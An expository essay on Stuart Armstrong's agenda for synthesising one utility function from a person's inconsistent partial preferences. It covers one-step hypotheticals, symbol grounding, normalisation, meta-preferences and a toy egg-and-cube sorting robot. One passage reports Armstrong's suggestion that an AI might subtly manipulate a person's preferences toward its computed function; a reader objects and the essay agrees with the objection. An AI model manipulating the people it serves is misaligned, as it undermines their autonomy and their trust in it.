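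A one-step hypothetical can still be about something strange. Armstrong suggests asking whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. He compares this to the first small step of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In a one-step hypothetical, though, the person considers the new problem with only the knowledge and judgment she already has.

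Another reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice that they later defend to stay consistent. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expected the answers to contradict one another depending on phrasing and timing, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. The later rationalising didn't worry him because nobody would ask most of the questions, though this reply depends on the AI being able to predict the answers.

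In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) illustrates the gap between theory and practice. He imagines asking someone what she would pay for a small violin, at many times and in many phrasings. Her answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and again if the questioner mentions that the violin is handmade. An AI could take the average, or it could try to work out which time of day represents her best, or whether she values handmade things or just had a brief warm feeling about the word. In practice, it would get one or two answers before the questions changed her attitude to the violin. It might do better by studying how she values other objects, learning how the time of day affects her, and correcting a single answer accordingly.

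A commenter on that post objected that people's opinions usually become more valid as they think longer, so the first answer might be the unreliable one. This is a good objection when the person is thinking for herself. The restriction guards against a questioner who steers her answers, but it also excludes some honest reflection. The agenda can recover some of that reflection, since a short question might show that she wants her considered opinions to count for more. However, a wish to adopt any view that someone argues for convincingly could allow unlimited persuasion, so Armstrong would accept such wishes only when a small amount of information is enough to meet their condition.

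A short question can also start a long chain of reasoning. In *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019), Armstrong asks whether ten firefighters should save a relic, said to be part of the True Cross, from the fire at Notre-Dame if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten will die. Someone might immediately think that no object is worth a life, which is a single judgement in a single model. Armstrong considered the relic's history, the feelings of religious people, the firefighters' acceptance of risk, their likely age, and a rule that a 10 per cent chance of ten deaths is about as bad as one certain death. He concluded that the relic probably wasn't worth the risk. He would have the AI record the separate judgements behind this answer and not treat the conclusion as a partial preference of its own.

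Language models make it much easier to ask such questions. A model can put short hypotheticals to a person in varied wording, separate a chain of reasoning into its parts, and predict her answers to questions it hasn't asked. But this reveals her partial models only if she reports them accurately. A chat with dozens of questions also goes well beyond a one-step hypothetical, and the earlier questions may change her later answers. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly placing the same question first in some conversations and last in others, then comparing the answers.

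### Weighing and sorting the answers

The AI also needs to know how strong each preference is. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a function J takes two situations and gives a number. Its sign shows which situation the person prefers, and its size is the preference's weight. Armstrong admits that this size is hard to define, though only the relative weights matter. The most direct evidence of these weights comes from partial models that include a trade-off, such as giving up cake for a month to feel fitter. But an evening craving may feel far stronger than a mild, lasting wish for good health, and the agenda has no agreed scale for comparing the two.

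Armstrong described extracting preferences and their weights as work for neuroscience. People might write down their thoughts while researchers recorded changes in their brains. Until that is possible, he would rely on indirect evidence, including what people say about themselves when they have no reason to lie. His *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the agenda to a simple artificial agent but concentrates on the later steps, so it doesn't test whether anyone could extract preferences from a brain.

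The AI then sorts the preferences it has found into three groups. Some are about the world, such as the cake eater's hope that the bakery stays open. Others are about herself, such as wanting to be someone who can say no. Meta-preferences are about her other preferences, such as wishing she enjoyed cake less. Armstrong illustrates the first two groups with his own preferences: he wants some human beings to understand black holes, which is about the world, and separately wants to understand them himself, which is about him. The next step treats the groups differently, but the boundaries between them aren't always clear. Someone who says "I want to be more generous" may be describing the person she hopes to become, or asking for her generous impulses to have more weight.

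Unconscious attitudes are harder to classify. Most people fear touching fire and are happy to keep that fear, while someone with a fear of flying may want to lose it. On a roller coaster, people want to feel some fear, but not so much that it paralyses them.

Some preferences rest on false beliefs. If a woman wants to date a man because she thinks he will make her happy and respected, the AI should record that she wants happiness and respect. If he would bring her neither, it should steer her away from him. People are especially likely to be wrong about situations far from their experience. They often expect lasting satisfaction from reaching a goal, but then get used to having reached it.

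One-step hypotheticals can include questions about heaven, hell or conscious plants, but Armstrong would normally give the answers less weight, however certain the person feels. The person's ordinary ideas may not apply in such cases, since a conscious plant would hardly be a plant in the usual sense. *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019) distinguishes what someone would judge if she were really in a distant situation from what she now expects to judge. Her present expectation counts as a real preference about that situation, even though it may change if she gets there, but Armstrong discounts it if it depends on a mistaken picture of the situation. His approach is cautious, but it can also reduce the weight of a firm moral conviction simply because the case is unusual.

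### Connecting thoughts to the world

Suppose the AI has found the thought "I wish I was rich" in a brain. It still has to establish which patterns of activity stand for "I" and "rich", and what they refer to. This is the problem of symbol grounding. Armstrong asks whether a particular symbol tracks a particular thing, rather than how symbols can mean anything at all, which philosophers have long argued about. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), he calls a variable X inside an agent a symbol for an outside variable x, within a set of environments E, if someone who knows X can predict x well in those environments. One measure of this is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about x.

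Researchers can test such a claim like any other prediction. If they think a pattern of neural firing means "rabbit", they can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. In the interview, Armstrong imagined a pattern that someone had labelled "hunger" but that occurred only during sex. The label would be wrong because the pattern would not predict that the person was going to eat.

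The set of environments is important because a symbol can work well in some and fail in others. *Syntax vs semantics* (2019) compares five ways to detect an intruder in a greenhouse. A door alarm really tracks the electric circuit in the door, so it fails when someone climbs through a window or the wind blows the door open. A heat-sensing camera covers more cases, but paint on the lens blinds it and a bear might set it off. A human guard is harder to fool, though a burglar disguised as a table might succeed. A well-resourced person devoted entirely to catching intruders does better than the guard, and a superintelligent robot does better still. Each detector is reliable in far more situations than the one before, so by this standard grounding is a matter of degree. None is perfect, and the crude door alarm sometimes catches a burglar that the camera misses.

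When two features always occur together, prediction can't separate them. If a program learns to tell black cats from white dogs, its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well, and only a white cat or a black dog could show which label fits better. Armstrong calls the ideas that regularly accompany a concept its *web of connotations*. The web for "cat" includes having paws, giving birth to live young and, less firmly, having fur. If every cat were one day grown in an artificial womb, giving birth would drop out of the web.

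Partial models mostly concern ordinary life, so the AI often doesn't need to separate a concept from its connotations. "Rich" might mean money in the bank, a secure home or freedom from unpleasant work. As long as the three usually occur together, choosing the wrong one will rarely lead to a bad decision.

Connotations can also help to establish what a word refers to. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, but can't be sure that the word means "rabbit". *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020) looks at which of the speaker's mental symbols occur together. The word more likely means "rabbit" if the symbol for fur is active whenever the symbol for "gavagai" is, and more likely means a meal if the fur symbol is always absent. This evidence makes some translations more probable than others,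 though it doesn't prove any of them.

The method breaks down if the AI searches for whatever correlates best. Next to a waterfall, it could list every state the water was in while a guard believed there was an intruder, and conclude that the guard's belief refers to those states. The match would be perfect but meaningless, because the list was defined to fit the belief. The opposite error is to choose an overcomplicated variable inside the brain. A clever enough program could calculate the temperature from a person's sensory input far more accurately than she can feel it, but its calculation wouldn't be her idea of "hot". Armstrong calls this kind of error overfitting. To prevent it, the AI has to choose outside variables that make sense on their own and inner variables that match how people actually use the concept. People would have to judge both, which would add further assumptions to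 the procedure.

### The trouble with "natural"

When a concept is unclear, its web of connotations can help determine what a preference refers to. For example, a shopper who wants natural food may have no definition of "natural" that would cover every future product. But people who use the word often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and Armstrong argues that these ideas extend to new situations better than "natural" does.

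Suppose a company starts making honey in steel tanks, without bees. An AI could find out whether the honey is healthy and how much pollution the factory causes, even though the question of whether it is natural may have no clear answer. If the honey does well on health and pollution but badly on tradition, the AI can estimate how much this shopper would like it from the weight she gives to each of these. The AI can sometimes use the same approach to find another way to satisfy a wish. Some people who reject artificial genetic modification would accept a crop with the same traits if farmers had bred it by selection. Others would refuse it because any deliberate redesign of plants worries them, so the AI has to find out which concern a person has.

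Replacing a word with its connotations can lose something. A shopper may care about naturalness itself and be annoyed to receive a healthy, traditional, non-polluting substitute. The connotations can also become unclear themselves. In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019), the post's author pointed out that someone who wants to be "healthy" might be content to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs in their present condition would not. With today's medicine the two wishes lead to much the same choices, so it may not be possible to tell from a person's present life which wish she has.

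### Objections from the agenda's readers

Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to extend partial preferences to all possible situations. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often comments on alignment research, disagreed. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He thought that people work out what they mean by such ideas through philosophy, so researchers might need to understand how philosophical reasoning works and teach it to an AI. Armstrong replied that the difficulty was part of symbol grounding, especially the web of connotations, and agreed that standard machine learning was not yet up to it. Reclassifying the problem doesn't make it easier, because connotations such as smiling, talking and having a brain go together in the people we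 meet, but don't clearly show how to classify a system that has only one of them.

Another reader argued that the finished utility function exists only in the AI's model of the person. People are clusters of atoms, the reader said, and preferences appear only after someone has chosen a way to describe those atoms as a person who wants things, so there is no separate set of "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong accepted this, and said it was one reason he wrote of synthesising the function rather than learning it. He suggested telling the public, less alarmingly, that people have no *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

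*Some Comments* raises a related concern that much of the difficulty may be hidden in finding the partial preferences. To recognise that someone is using a particular model, the AI may already need a broad ability to interpret people as having beliefs and desires. Training it to predict people doesn't guarantee that ability, because the best predictions may come from describing a person at a finer level than the one at which she has values. A commenter replied that powerful AI will need to generalise well anyway, and that it could ask people about cases where its plausible interpretations disagree. The post's author doubted that people could reliably say what they value in unfamiliar cases. Each extra question would also take the person further from the short first answers Armstrong's method relies on.

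A further objection is that the AI poses a second grounding problem. Even if researchers establish what "rich" refers to in a woman's brain, someone still has to connect her concept to the AI's own internal representation of the world. The reader who raised this wondered whether solving both problems would make partial preferences unnecessary, since designers could point to the AI's own concept of "human values". But knowing what people mean by a phrase doesn't determine what one person wants when her wishes conflict or don't cover the situation. Even if the cake eater and the AI agreed completely on what "cake", "health" and "self-control" refer to, the AI would still have to decide how much each should count.

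## Combining conflicting preferences into one utility function

The AI now has an enormous list of weighted partial preferences, with conflicts and gaps. The next step in Armstrong's agenda is to combine these into one *synthesised utility function*, which he writes as U_H for a person H. An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, was a first attempt at getting one consistent reward function out of a single person's inconsistent values. Armstrong kept that title's modest standard for U_H, which he wanted to be adequate rather than elegant because pursuing elegance might sacrifice things that people really care about.

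### From scattered judgements to one sum

The basic procedure has four stages.

1. Group similar partial preferences. The cake eater's reactions to "Would you like some cake?" and "Shall I save you a slice?" belong in one group, and her worries about her heart and her weight in another.
2. Generalise each group to all possible situations. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a dislike of violence, pain and theft everywhere. It still covers only that one concern, so it doesn't rank two situations that differ only in the music that is playing.
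3. Normalise the resulting functions, which means putting them on a common scale.
4. Multiply each function by its weight and add them all up.

The second stage needs *regularisation*, a penalty for needlessly complicated answers. Without it, the AI could produce what Armstrong calls an "utterly useless" function, which agrees with every judgement on the list but assigns arbitrary numbers to everything else.

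He would group the preferences using standard machine learning, guided in places by the person's own ideas. If she strongly wishes to be free of bias, for example, the AI could sort her preferences by whether they fit her idea of a bias.

Armstrong didn't think contradictions between preferences were as serious as they look, since people can usually find a compromise. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. He expected such compromises to emerge naturally from the weighted sum. They do if some option scores fairly well on both preferences, or if each preference matters less once the person has partly satisfied it. Otherwise, the sum is largest when the person satisfies one preference fully and the other not at all.

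### Putting preferences on one scale

The third stage is necessary because the numbers in a utility function have no natural scale. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that average happiness is what matters and 1 per cent confident that total happiness is. She can create one person with a happiness of 2 or a thousand people with a happiness of 1 each. If she weights the raw numbers by her confidence and adds them, the first option scores 2 and the second scores 10.99, so the theory she barely believes determines the result because its numbers are bigger.

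Armstrong and three Oxford colleagues, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, looked for a principled solution and compared several ways to rescale each function separately. *Min-max* normalisation sets the gap between the worst and best outcomes to 1. *Mean-max* does the same for the gap between the average and best outcomes. *Variance* normalisation gives every function the same spread around its average.

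The choice can change which option ranks highest. Suppose the cake eater's menu has cake, salad, soup and fruit. Her pleasure function has a weight of 1.2 and gives 1 to cake and 0 to the rest. Her health function has a weight of 1 and gives 0 to cake and 1 to the rest. The averages count each dish equally.

| Normalisation | Score for cake | Score for each other dish | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
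| Min-max | 1.2 | 1.0 | Cake |
| Mean-max | 1.6 | 4.0 | Anything else |
| Variance | 2.8 | 2.3 | Cake |

Mean-max favours health here because the average dish is healthy. The average health score is only 0.25 below the best, so stretching that gap to 1 multiplies the health function by four. If the menu had only cake and salad, cake would win under mean-max too. Adding soup reverses the result, even though both functions give soup the same score as salad.

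Armstrong had long preferred mean-max because it seemed to give every function an equal chance of moving the outcome away from what random behaviour would produce. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he acknowledged that "random" isn't well defined, which is the problem the soup illustrates. Min-max avoids this problem because adding a copy of an existing option changes neither the worst outcome nor the best. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets min-max as the amount a person would pay to keep someone with exactly opposite aims from making decisions for her. Armstrong found it odd that the worst case mattered so much, and thought this might invite extortion, but min-max had the best formal properties of the methods studied.

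The journal article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead for variance as the most plausible way to give every person or theory an equal say. Armstrong worried that variance can give a different answer when someone splits one situation into two that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

When all the preferences belong to one person, her choices are another source of information. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* proposes that the AI find a general formula for how she trades one thing against another. The formula would smooth out noise in her answers and respect limits set by her meta-preferences. This seems a better basis than any statistical rule, because it relies on evidence about her rather than on the set of available options. The formula is weakest for choices she has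 never had to make, where the AI would be extending it beyond the evidence.

### Fitting the gaps instead of adding

Armstrong later found a fault in normalising preferences and adding them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. Each preference adds half a point to the better option and takes half a point from the worse one. A and B each end up with 1 point, even though she prefers A to B, because B also gains points from being preferred to D and E, which were never compared with A. If she also prefers B to another option, F, B scores higher than A.

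*Toy model piece 5* replaces the addition with a fitting problem. A preference with weight w is treated as a request that the better option score w points more than the worse one. When the requests conflict, the AI chooses the utility function U that minimises

E(U) = the sum, over all preferences, of w × the average of (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))².

Armstrong calls this quantity the *energy*. It resembles the energy in a set of springs that connect the options, each with a natural length of w. In the example, B now lies halfway between A and C, which are 4/3 apart. A and C would be 2 apart if the AI used only the comparisons of A with B and B with C, and 1 apart if it used only the comparison of A with C.

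This method is also less vulnerable to mistakes in the grouping. If the AI fails to notice that three of the cake eater's answers express the same preference, adding them triples the gap between cake and salad. The energy method leaves the gap unchanged when those answers are the only evidence about it, and otherwise gives them too much influence.

The weight in the formula determines both how far apart two options should be in utility and how much it matters to get that distance right. Armstrong thought the two generally go together in humans. One exception is someone who is completely certain that she very slightly prefers tea to coffee.

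Energy minimisation can't compare options that no chain of preferences connects, so Armstrong gives each separate group of connected options the same average score. A reader had criticised this sort of centring in an earlier version, and it causes problems again in the toy model below.

### Preferences about oneself

Armstrong doubted that some preferences should be added together at all. He values reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and would be content to work on only one of them if it did more good. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if he never read again. Generosity and reading are among his preferences about himself, which he calls *identity preferences*.

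If U_G measures generosity, U_R measures reading and the λs are weights, the ordinary combination is

λ_G U_G + λ_R U_R.

For identity preferences he suggested a *smooth minimum*, which depends mostly on whichever value is lower:

(λ_G e^(−U_G) U_G + λ_R e^(−U_R) U_R) / (e^(−U_G) + e^(−U_R)).

Suppose he has ten free hours, an hour of generosity is worth 1, an hour of reading is worth 1.1, and both λs are 1.

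| Use of ten hours | U_G | U_R | Sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reading | 0 | 11 | 11.0 | 0.0002 |
| Five hours of each | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.19 |
| All generosity | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0005 |

The sum favours spending every hour reading, because reading is slightly more valuable. The smooth minimum strongly favours dividing the time.

A defect of this formula is that the score can fall when one value rises. If he does nothing generous, increasing U_R from 1 to 11 lowers the score from about 0.27 to almost zero, so he would score higher by reading less. Another common smooth minimum, −ln(e^(−U_G) + e^(−U_R)), would serve the same purpose and always rises when either value rises.

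Armstrong thought that the person's own trade-offs should ultimately decide how to combine her preferences, including those about her identity. He still treated identity preferences separately in the agenda because they seemed fragile and he wanted to be cautious. If the cake eater's preferences were simply summed, enough good evenings with cake could entirely outweigh her wish to be someone who can say no. A smooth minimum would require her to say no sometimes.

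### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference, such as the cake eater's wish to enjoy cake less, changes the weights of other preferences instead of adding another term to the sum. If her liking for cake has a weight of 6 and the meta-preference against it has a weight of 2, the liking might enter the sum with a weight of 4.

In the agenda, meta-preferences influence the result but don't automatically override other preferences. Someone may vaguely wish to live by a formal code of conduct and also deeply love a person the code would require her to give up. Her love has a large weight, which the weak meta-preference reduces only slightly. Armstrong would let the more reflective wish prevail only in people who strongly want it to, whereas philosophers sometimes assume that it should prevail.

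To prevent circular references, Armstrong puts meta-preferences in order and lets each refer only to those below it. The AI combines the highest level first, uses the result to adjust the weights on the next level, and continues down to ordinary preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this as top-down aggregation in which the procedure itself changes after each level.

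Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself, so they can change the procedure. A person might want simple principles to count for more, or want rational argument to settle her conflicts. The agenda combines these preferences by the standard method, then uses the result to change how it combines everything else. It allows preferences about the process, such as "give simple preferences extra weight", but not about the result, such as "U_H should be simple". If someone rejects the standard method, the method is still applied to that preference, because the AI needs a starting procedure that always produces an answer.

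A commenter on *A theory of human values* agreed that designers must eventually hand control to a framework they have chosen in advance, but was very unsure how to combine a person's basic preferences if that person had no meta-preferences about how to do it. Most people have never thought about the question, so the designers' default would mostly determine how their preferences are combined.

Armstrong was also reluctant to let any meta-preference remove a preference completely. *Synthesising divergent preferences* works through an example from population ethics, the study of how to value the number of people as well as their welfare. He preferred to keep unwanted intuitions in a very weak form, because a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions and because he thought most imagined AI catastrophes came from utility functions that were too simple.

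### When preferences refer to themselves

The ordering excludes preferences that refer to themselves, but people have some of these. The meta-preference "penalise all simple meta-preferences", for example, is itself simple. If it removes everything it penalises, it removes itself, and then nothing is left to justify the removal, so neither keeping it nor removing it is consistent.

A milder version has a solution. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1 and reduces the weight of every simple meta-preference, including itself, by its own final weight w. Then w = 1 − w, so w is one half. But an AI that tried to find w by recalculating it repeatedly would get 0, then 1, then 0 again. One reader had suggested letting values revise one another for a fixed number of rounds, which is equivalent to that many meta-levels. In this case, the result would depend on whether the number of rounds was odd or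 even.

Self-reference can also strengthen a preference. The preference "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it supports itself and could grow stronger each time the AI took it into account. Armstrong thought formal paradoxes of this kind were probably solvable with existing ideas about reasoning under logical uncertainty.

Armstrong was more worried about people's tendency to reject values because someone has assigned them. If an AI tells a woman "this is what you really prefer", she may well answer "no!", even if she would have accepted the same description from a friend. In effect, she prefers to reject any U_H that any procedure computes, so revising U_H to satisfy her would only produce another function for her to reject.

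Armstrong's more attractive suggestion, which he credits to Tim Genewein, is to involve the person in constructing the utility function. The AI could propose a first version and refine it with her. He also suggested that if the designers were confident that U_H was fairly safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it. A reader objected that she might find out, rebel more strongly and stop trusting the AI. The reader thought it better to let her change U_H and learn from the results. The objection is persuasive. The agenda guards against steering her preferences while measuring them, so it would make little sense to allow steering afterwards.

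In November 2019, Armstrong still described the treatment of meta-preferences as unfinished. *Ultra-simplified research agenda* lists them as something designers would need to deal with "somehow", even after an AI understood how people model one another's values.

### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

Armstrong combined all these pieces in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot works in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins. Blue eggs (bleggs) and red cubes (rubes) arrive on the belt, which moves one square to the right at each of a thousand time steps and eventually carries them out of the room. The robot can pick objects up and drop them on the floor or in a bin. Sloppy training has left its preferences inconsistent, so the weights below are averages over many ways of asking the same question.

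| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | None |
| Each step right on the belt is bad | 1 | 1 |

The robot also prefers some floor tiles to others, but with a weight of only 0.001. Armstrong assumes that machine learning would classify these preferences as unimportant and ignore them.

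The weights for rubes conflict. Going from the wrong bin to the floor is worth 12 and from the floor to the right bin another 12, which makes 24, but the direct comparison of the bins gives only 20. Let x be the value of moving a rube from the floor to the right bin. By symmetry, moving it from the wrong bin to the floor is also worth x. The AI therefore minimises

20(20 − 2x)² + 12(12 − x)² + 12(12 − x)².

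The minimum is at x = (20² + 12²)/(2 × 20 + 12), or about 10.46, which is between the 10 implied by the direct comparison and the 12 implied by the other two. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. If V_r is 1 for a rube in the right bin and −1 for one in the wrong bin, and V_b does the same for bleggs, the utility so far is

10.46V_r + 8.60V_b.

The belt adds a further term, which subtracts 4.44 if the robot lets a rube leave the room and 2 if it lets a blegg leave. A blegg at the left end of the belt scores +2, which Armstrong found odd. By common sense it would score 0, with one point less for each step to the right. The robot has no preference that compares bleggs on the belt with bleggs on the floor, so no chain of comparisons connects the two, and the rule about equal averages gives some belt positions scores above zero. A robot without enough time to reach a bin would therefore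 score higher by leaving a blegg at the left end of the belt than by leaving it on the floor.

The robot's meta-preferences remove this problem. One of them, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It reduces the weights of the two belt preferences from 2 and 1 to zero. The belt term disappears, even though it included penalties as large as 4.44, because the meta-preference acts on the weights and not on the final scores. This also discards preferences completely, which Armstrong elsewhere wanted to avoid.

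Another meta-preference, with a weight of 1, favours treating rubes and bleggs alike. It moves every remaining weight one point towards its counterpart, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18, and 12 and 9 become 11 and 10. Minimising the energy again gives 9.84V_r + 9.22V_b. A weight of 1.5 or more would have made the two kinds of object equal.

A third meta-preference changes the synthesis itself by reducing each weight by its standard deviation, which measures how much the robot's answers vary. This subtracts 1 from the weights that compare the bins directly and 2 from the others, giving 9V_r + 8.40V_b. The final function mixes this version with the previous one, in proportion to the weight of the meta-preference and a default weight for the standard procedure. If the two weights are equal, the result is about 9.42V_r + 8.81V_b. The designers have to choose the default weight, because nothing in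 the robot determines it.

Armstrong then adds a second robot. When asked in advance, the first robot doesn't mind which of them does the sorting, so its utility is the sum of the two scores. But when asked halfway through, it wants to achieve at least as much as the other. He represents this with a smoothed version of the smaller of twice its own score and the combined score. If it has 10 points and the other has 30, the two numbers are 20 and 40, so only its own work raises the smaller one. If it has 30 and the other has 10, the numbers are 60 and 40, and either robot's work helps equally. The robot may mistakenly expect the plain sum to describe its later wishes. If it has a strong meta-preference for being guided by those wishes, the AI corrects the mistake.

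The last part of the model introduces objects that are neither bleggs nor rubes. The AI could ignore purple cubes, score them as partial rubes, or use the two spare bins for intermediate shapes. If living or glowing things arrive, the robot can press a button to stop them. A cautious robot that still had its belt preferences might value the button at up to 6.44 when the object is equivalent to a rube glued to a blegg, because that is the penalty for letting both leave. Without the belt term, the button is worth nothing. The meta-preference that simplified the utility function therefore also removed the robot's reason to avoid situations it doesn't understand.

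After working through the example, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. He had hoped to use an agent from the machine learning literature, but couldn't find one with suitable overlapping preferences that was easy enough to interpret. He therefore did the grouping by hand and assumed that a learning algorithm would correctly separate noise from real preferences. One reader pointed out that people have trouble using a consistent scale for things that differ greatly in value, and don't notice it. An AI would have to learn about these errors from something other than people's answers, and the robot's weights contain none of them.

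### How much one number matters

Suppose six rubes and seven bleggs are lying on the floor, where they score zero, and the robot has time to sort all of one kind but none of the other. The table shows which kind the robot would choose under several changes, starting from the utility before any meta-preferences are applied.

| Version | Value per rube | Value per blegg | Six rubes | Seven bleggs | Choice |
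|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 10.46 | 8.60 | 62.8 | 60.2 | Rubes |
| Rube bin comparison reduced from 20 to 18 | 9.75 | 8.60 | 58.5 | 60.2 | Bleggs |
| All preferences equally important in the fitting | 10.67 | 8.67 | 64.0 | 60.7 | Rubes |
| Min-max applied separately to rubes and bleggs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Bleggs |
| After the symmetry meta-preference | 9.84 | 9.22 | 59.0 | 64.5 | Bleggs |

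Every version puts rubes in the rube bin and bleggs in the blegg bin, so the details don't affect the robot's ordinary work, but they do affect its choice between the two kinds. With the other weights unchanged, that choice switches when the weight of 20 falls below about 18.8. The weight has a standard deviation of 1, so if the answers follow a normal distribution, an AI that heard only one phrasing would make the wrong choice about one time in eight.

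Armstrong acknowledged that the synthesis leaves many choices to the designers, and hoped these choices wouldn't matter much. The example supports that hope when all the preferences agree. But the cake eater needs help because her preferences disagree, and a slightly different weight on one of them could change what the assistant orders.

### Combining different people's functions

The agenda produces a utility function for one person and leaves it to others to decide how to combine several. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers the obvious method of weighting each function by some measure of how strongly the person feels, then adding them. This brings back all the problems of scale and adds a new one, because people may try to influence the result. Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill found that under every method they studied, someone can sometimes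 gain by misrepresenting her preferences.

Adding up people's preferences can also give a majority too much power. Suppose nine people would each gain 2 points from seeing an unpopular neighbour humiliated, and the neighbour would lose 10. The total is 18 − 10 = 8, so an AI that maximises the sum would arrange the humiliation.

One remedy is to remove all preferences about other people before adding up the rest. That protects the neighbour, but it also removes the wish that others should have basic rights, along with most views about how society should work. Armstrong suggested removing only anti-altruistic preferences, which are preferences for other people to suffer. The nine people's enjoyment then no longer counts, and the total is −10. Punishment would still be acceptable as a deterrent or as retribution that a victim wants, but not for the sake of abstract justice. He thought a majority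 might accept this rule in a negotiation, since people often care more about their own lives than about controlling others.

The rule is hard to define precisely. Wanting high status may seem harmless, but status is relative, so one person gains it only when others lose it. An AI that deleted every wish to be above other people would remove much of what some people live for, but keeping all such wishes would preserve some spiteful ones that pass for ambition. The distinction depends on whether a person who wishes to come first is imagining her own success or someone else's defeat.

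## Judging whether the synthesised function is good enough

Once an AI has combined the cake eater's preferences into one function, somebody has to decide whether to let the AI act on it. Engineers usually test a program by comparing its output with the right answer. Here, as Armstrong accepted, there is no separate right answer, because the procedure itself defines what the cake eater prefers.

### Criteria from outside the synthesis

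Armstrong raised this problem in the 2019 agenda. If U_H combines everything a person prefers, the only grounds for calling it a disaster seem to be more preferences, which should already have gone into the synthesis. His answer is that some concerns don't fit the form of a partial preference. One is the fear of a *siren world*, a future that looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but would be terrible to live in. This fear is hard to express as a comparison between two imagined situations, because the siren world looks like the better one.

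Armstrong would keep a few such concerns out of the synthesis, state them as formally as possible, and have people or the AI check the finished function against them. He also thought it sensible to appoint a "Last Judge", who would inspect the function and could reject it. A judge who relied on appearances would also approve a siren world, so the judge would need those criteria and some way to investigate what the function would lead to.

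He expected the synthesis itself to prevent many disasters because it includes people's broadest preferences as well as their narrow ones. Suppose the AI extends a woman's preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth so badly that together they favour killing everyone. Her strong preference against killing everyone would count against that result. But it is one term in a weighted sum, so it prevents the disaster only if it outweighs the combined gain on the badly extended preferences.

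A small change in one weight made Armstrong's sorting robot choose differently. He told the Future of Life Institute that changes in the outcome are acceptable if its quality stays about the same. His example was someone who cares equally about total and average happiness. If the split were 45 to 55 instead, a powerful AI might build a very different future, and each future might score very badly under the other version of the function. But few people who value the two "about the same" mean exactly 50 per cent each, so if an even split avoids disaster, a slightly uneven one should too. Designers can test this without knowing the right answer, by varying the uncertain choices and checking whether any version leads to something people would reject. Armstrong wanted researchers to run the synthesis in complicated toy environments, where they might also discover criteria nobody had thought of.

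Consistency would be easier to check, but it isn't enough. Some philosophers aim for *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person has revised her preferences until they are consistent with each other and with her meta-preferences. Someone with no preferences at all would meet that standard. Armstrong also thought that pushing people towards equilibrium would simplify their values and lose much of what they care about.

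In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner questioned whether people should design so many parts by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years building in features that made sense to them, but much larger models with more computing power later did better. Armstrong replied in the interview that image researchers can see whether a change improves accuracy, whereas no amount of data can show designers that they have oversimplified someone's values. He therefore added constraints by hand to rule out disasters. This is a good reason not to rely on data alone, but without a right answer to check against, it is also hard to tell whether his constraints are correct.

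### Why a utility function

People's preferences are very far from being a utility function, and Armstrong gave practical reasons for turning them into one. The first is stability. Suppose a diner would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse. She will probably notice the cycle and stop, but the dessert she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong worried that more important values could drift in the same way, especially once people can alter their own minds. He thought human values would soon settle into something stable anyway, and that it was better to choose the result than to leave it to chance.

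The second reason is that designers can move a utility function from one agent or situation to another more easily than other kinds of goal. If the cake eater replaced her household assistant, the new assistant could start with the old one's function.

Armstrong also argued that utility functions can express almost any preference. A strict moral rule, for example, can be written as a function that gives 1 to every history in which nobody breaks the rule and 0 to the rest. Even a wish to have one's preferences depend on the order of events can be written as a function of that order. He conceded that such functions may lack the properties people expect of a utility function, since the one for the moral rule behaves like a simple ban. This generality also weakens the case for insisting on a utility function, because almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises one.

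One reader of the agenda doubted that a utility function was the right type of object for goals such as accepting correction. Whether an AI lets its owner switch it off depends on how it makes decisions, so a natural test would score a description of its decision process. A utility function instead assigns utility to a state or history of the world. To convert the test, designers would need to work out the decision process from the state of the world, then turn the score into utility. The reader thought that an AI with superhuman prediction might manage this, but that for any other AI each step added a chance of error. Even so, the reader accepted that the agenda needed some formal synthesis, and that defining goals over histories might be what keeps them stable as an AI becomes more intelligent.

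Another reader asked what the function would take as its input, and whether that would include the AI's own internal state. Other designs can let the AI learn its model of the world as it goes, but Armstrong's plan seems to require the designers to decide on the inputs first, because the function has to be defined over something.

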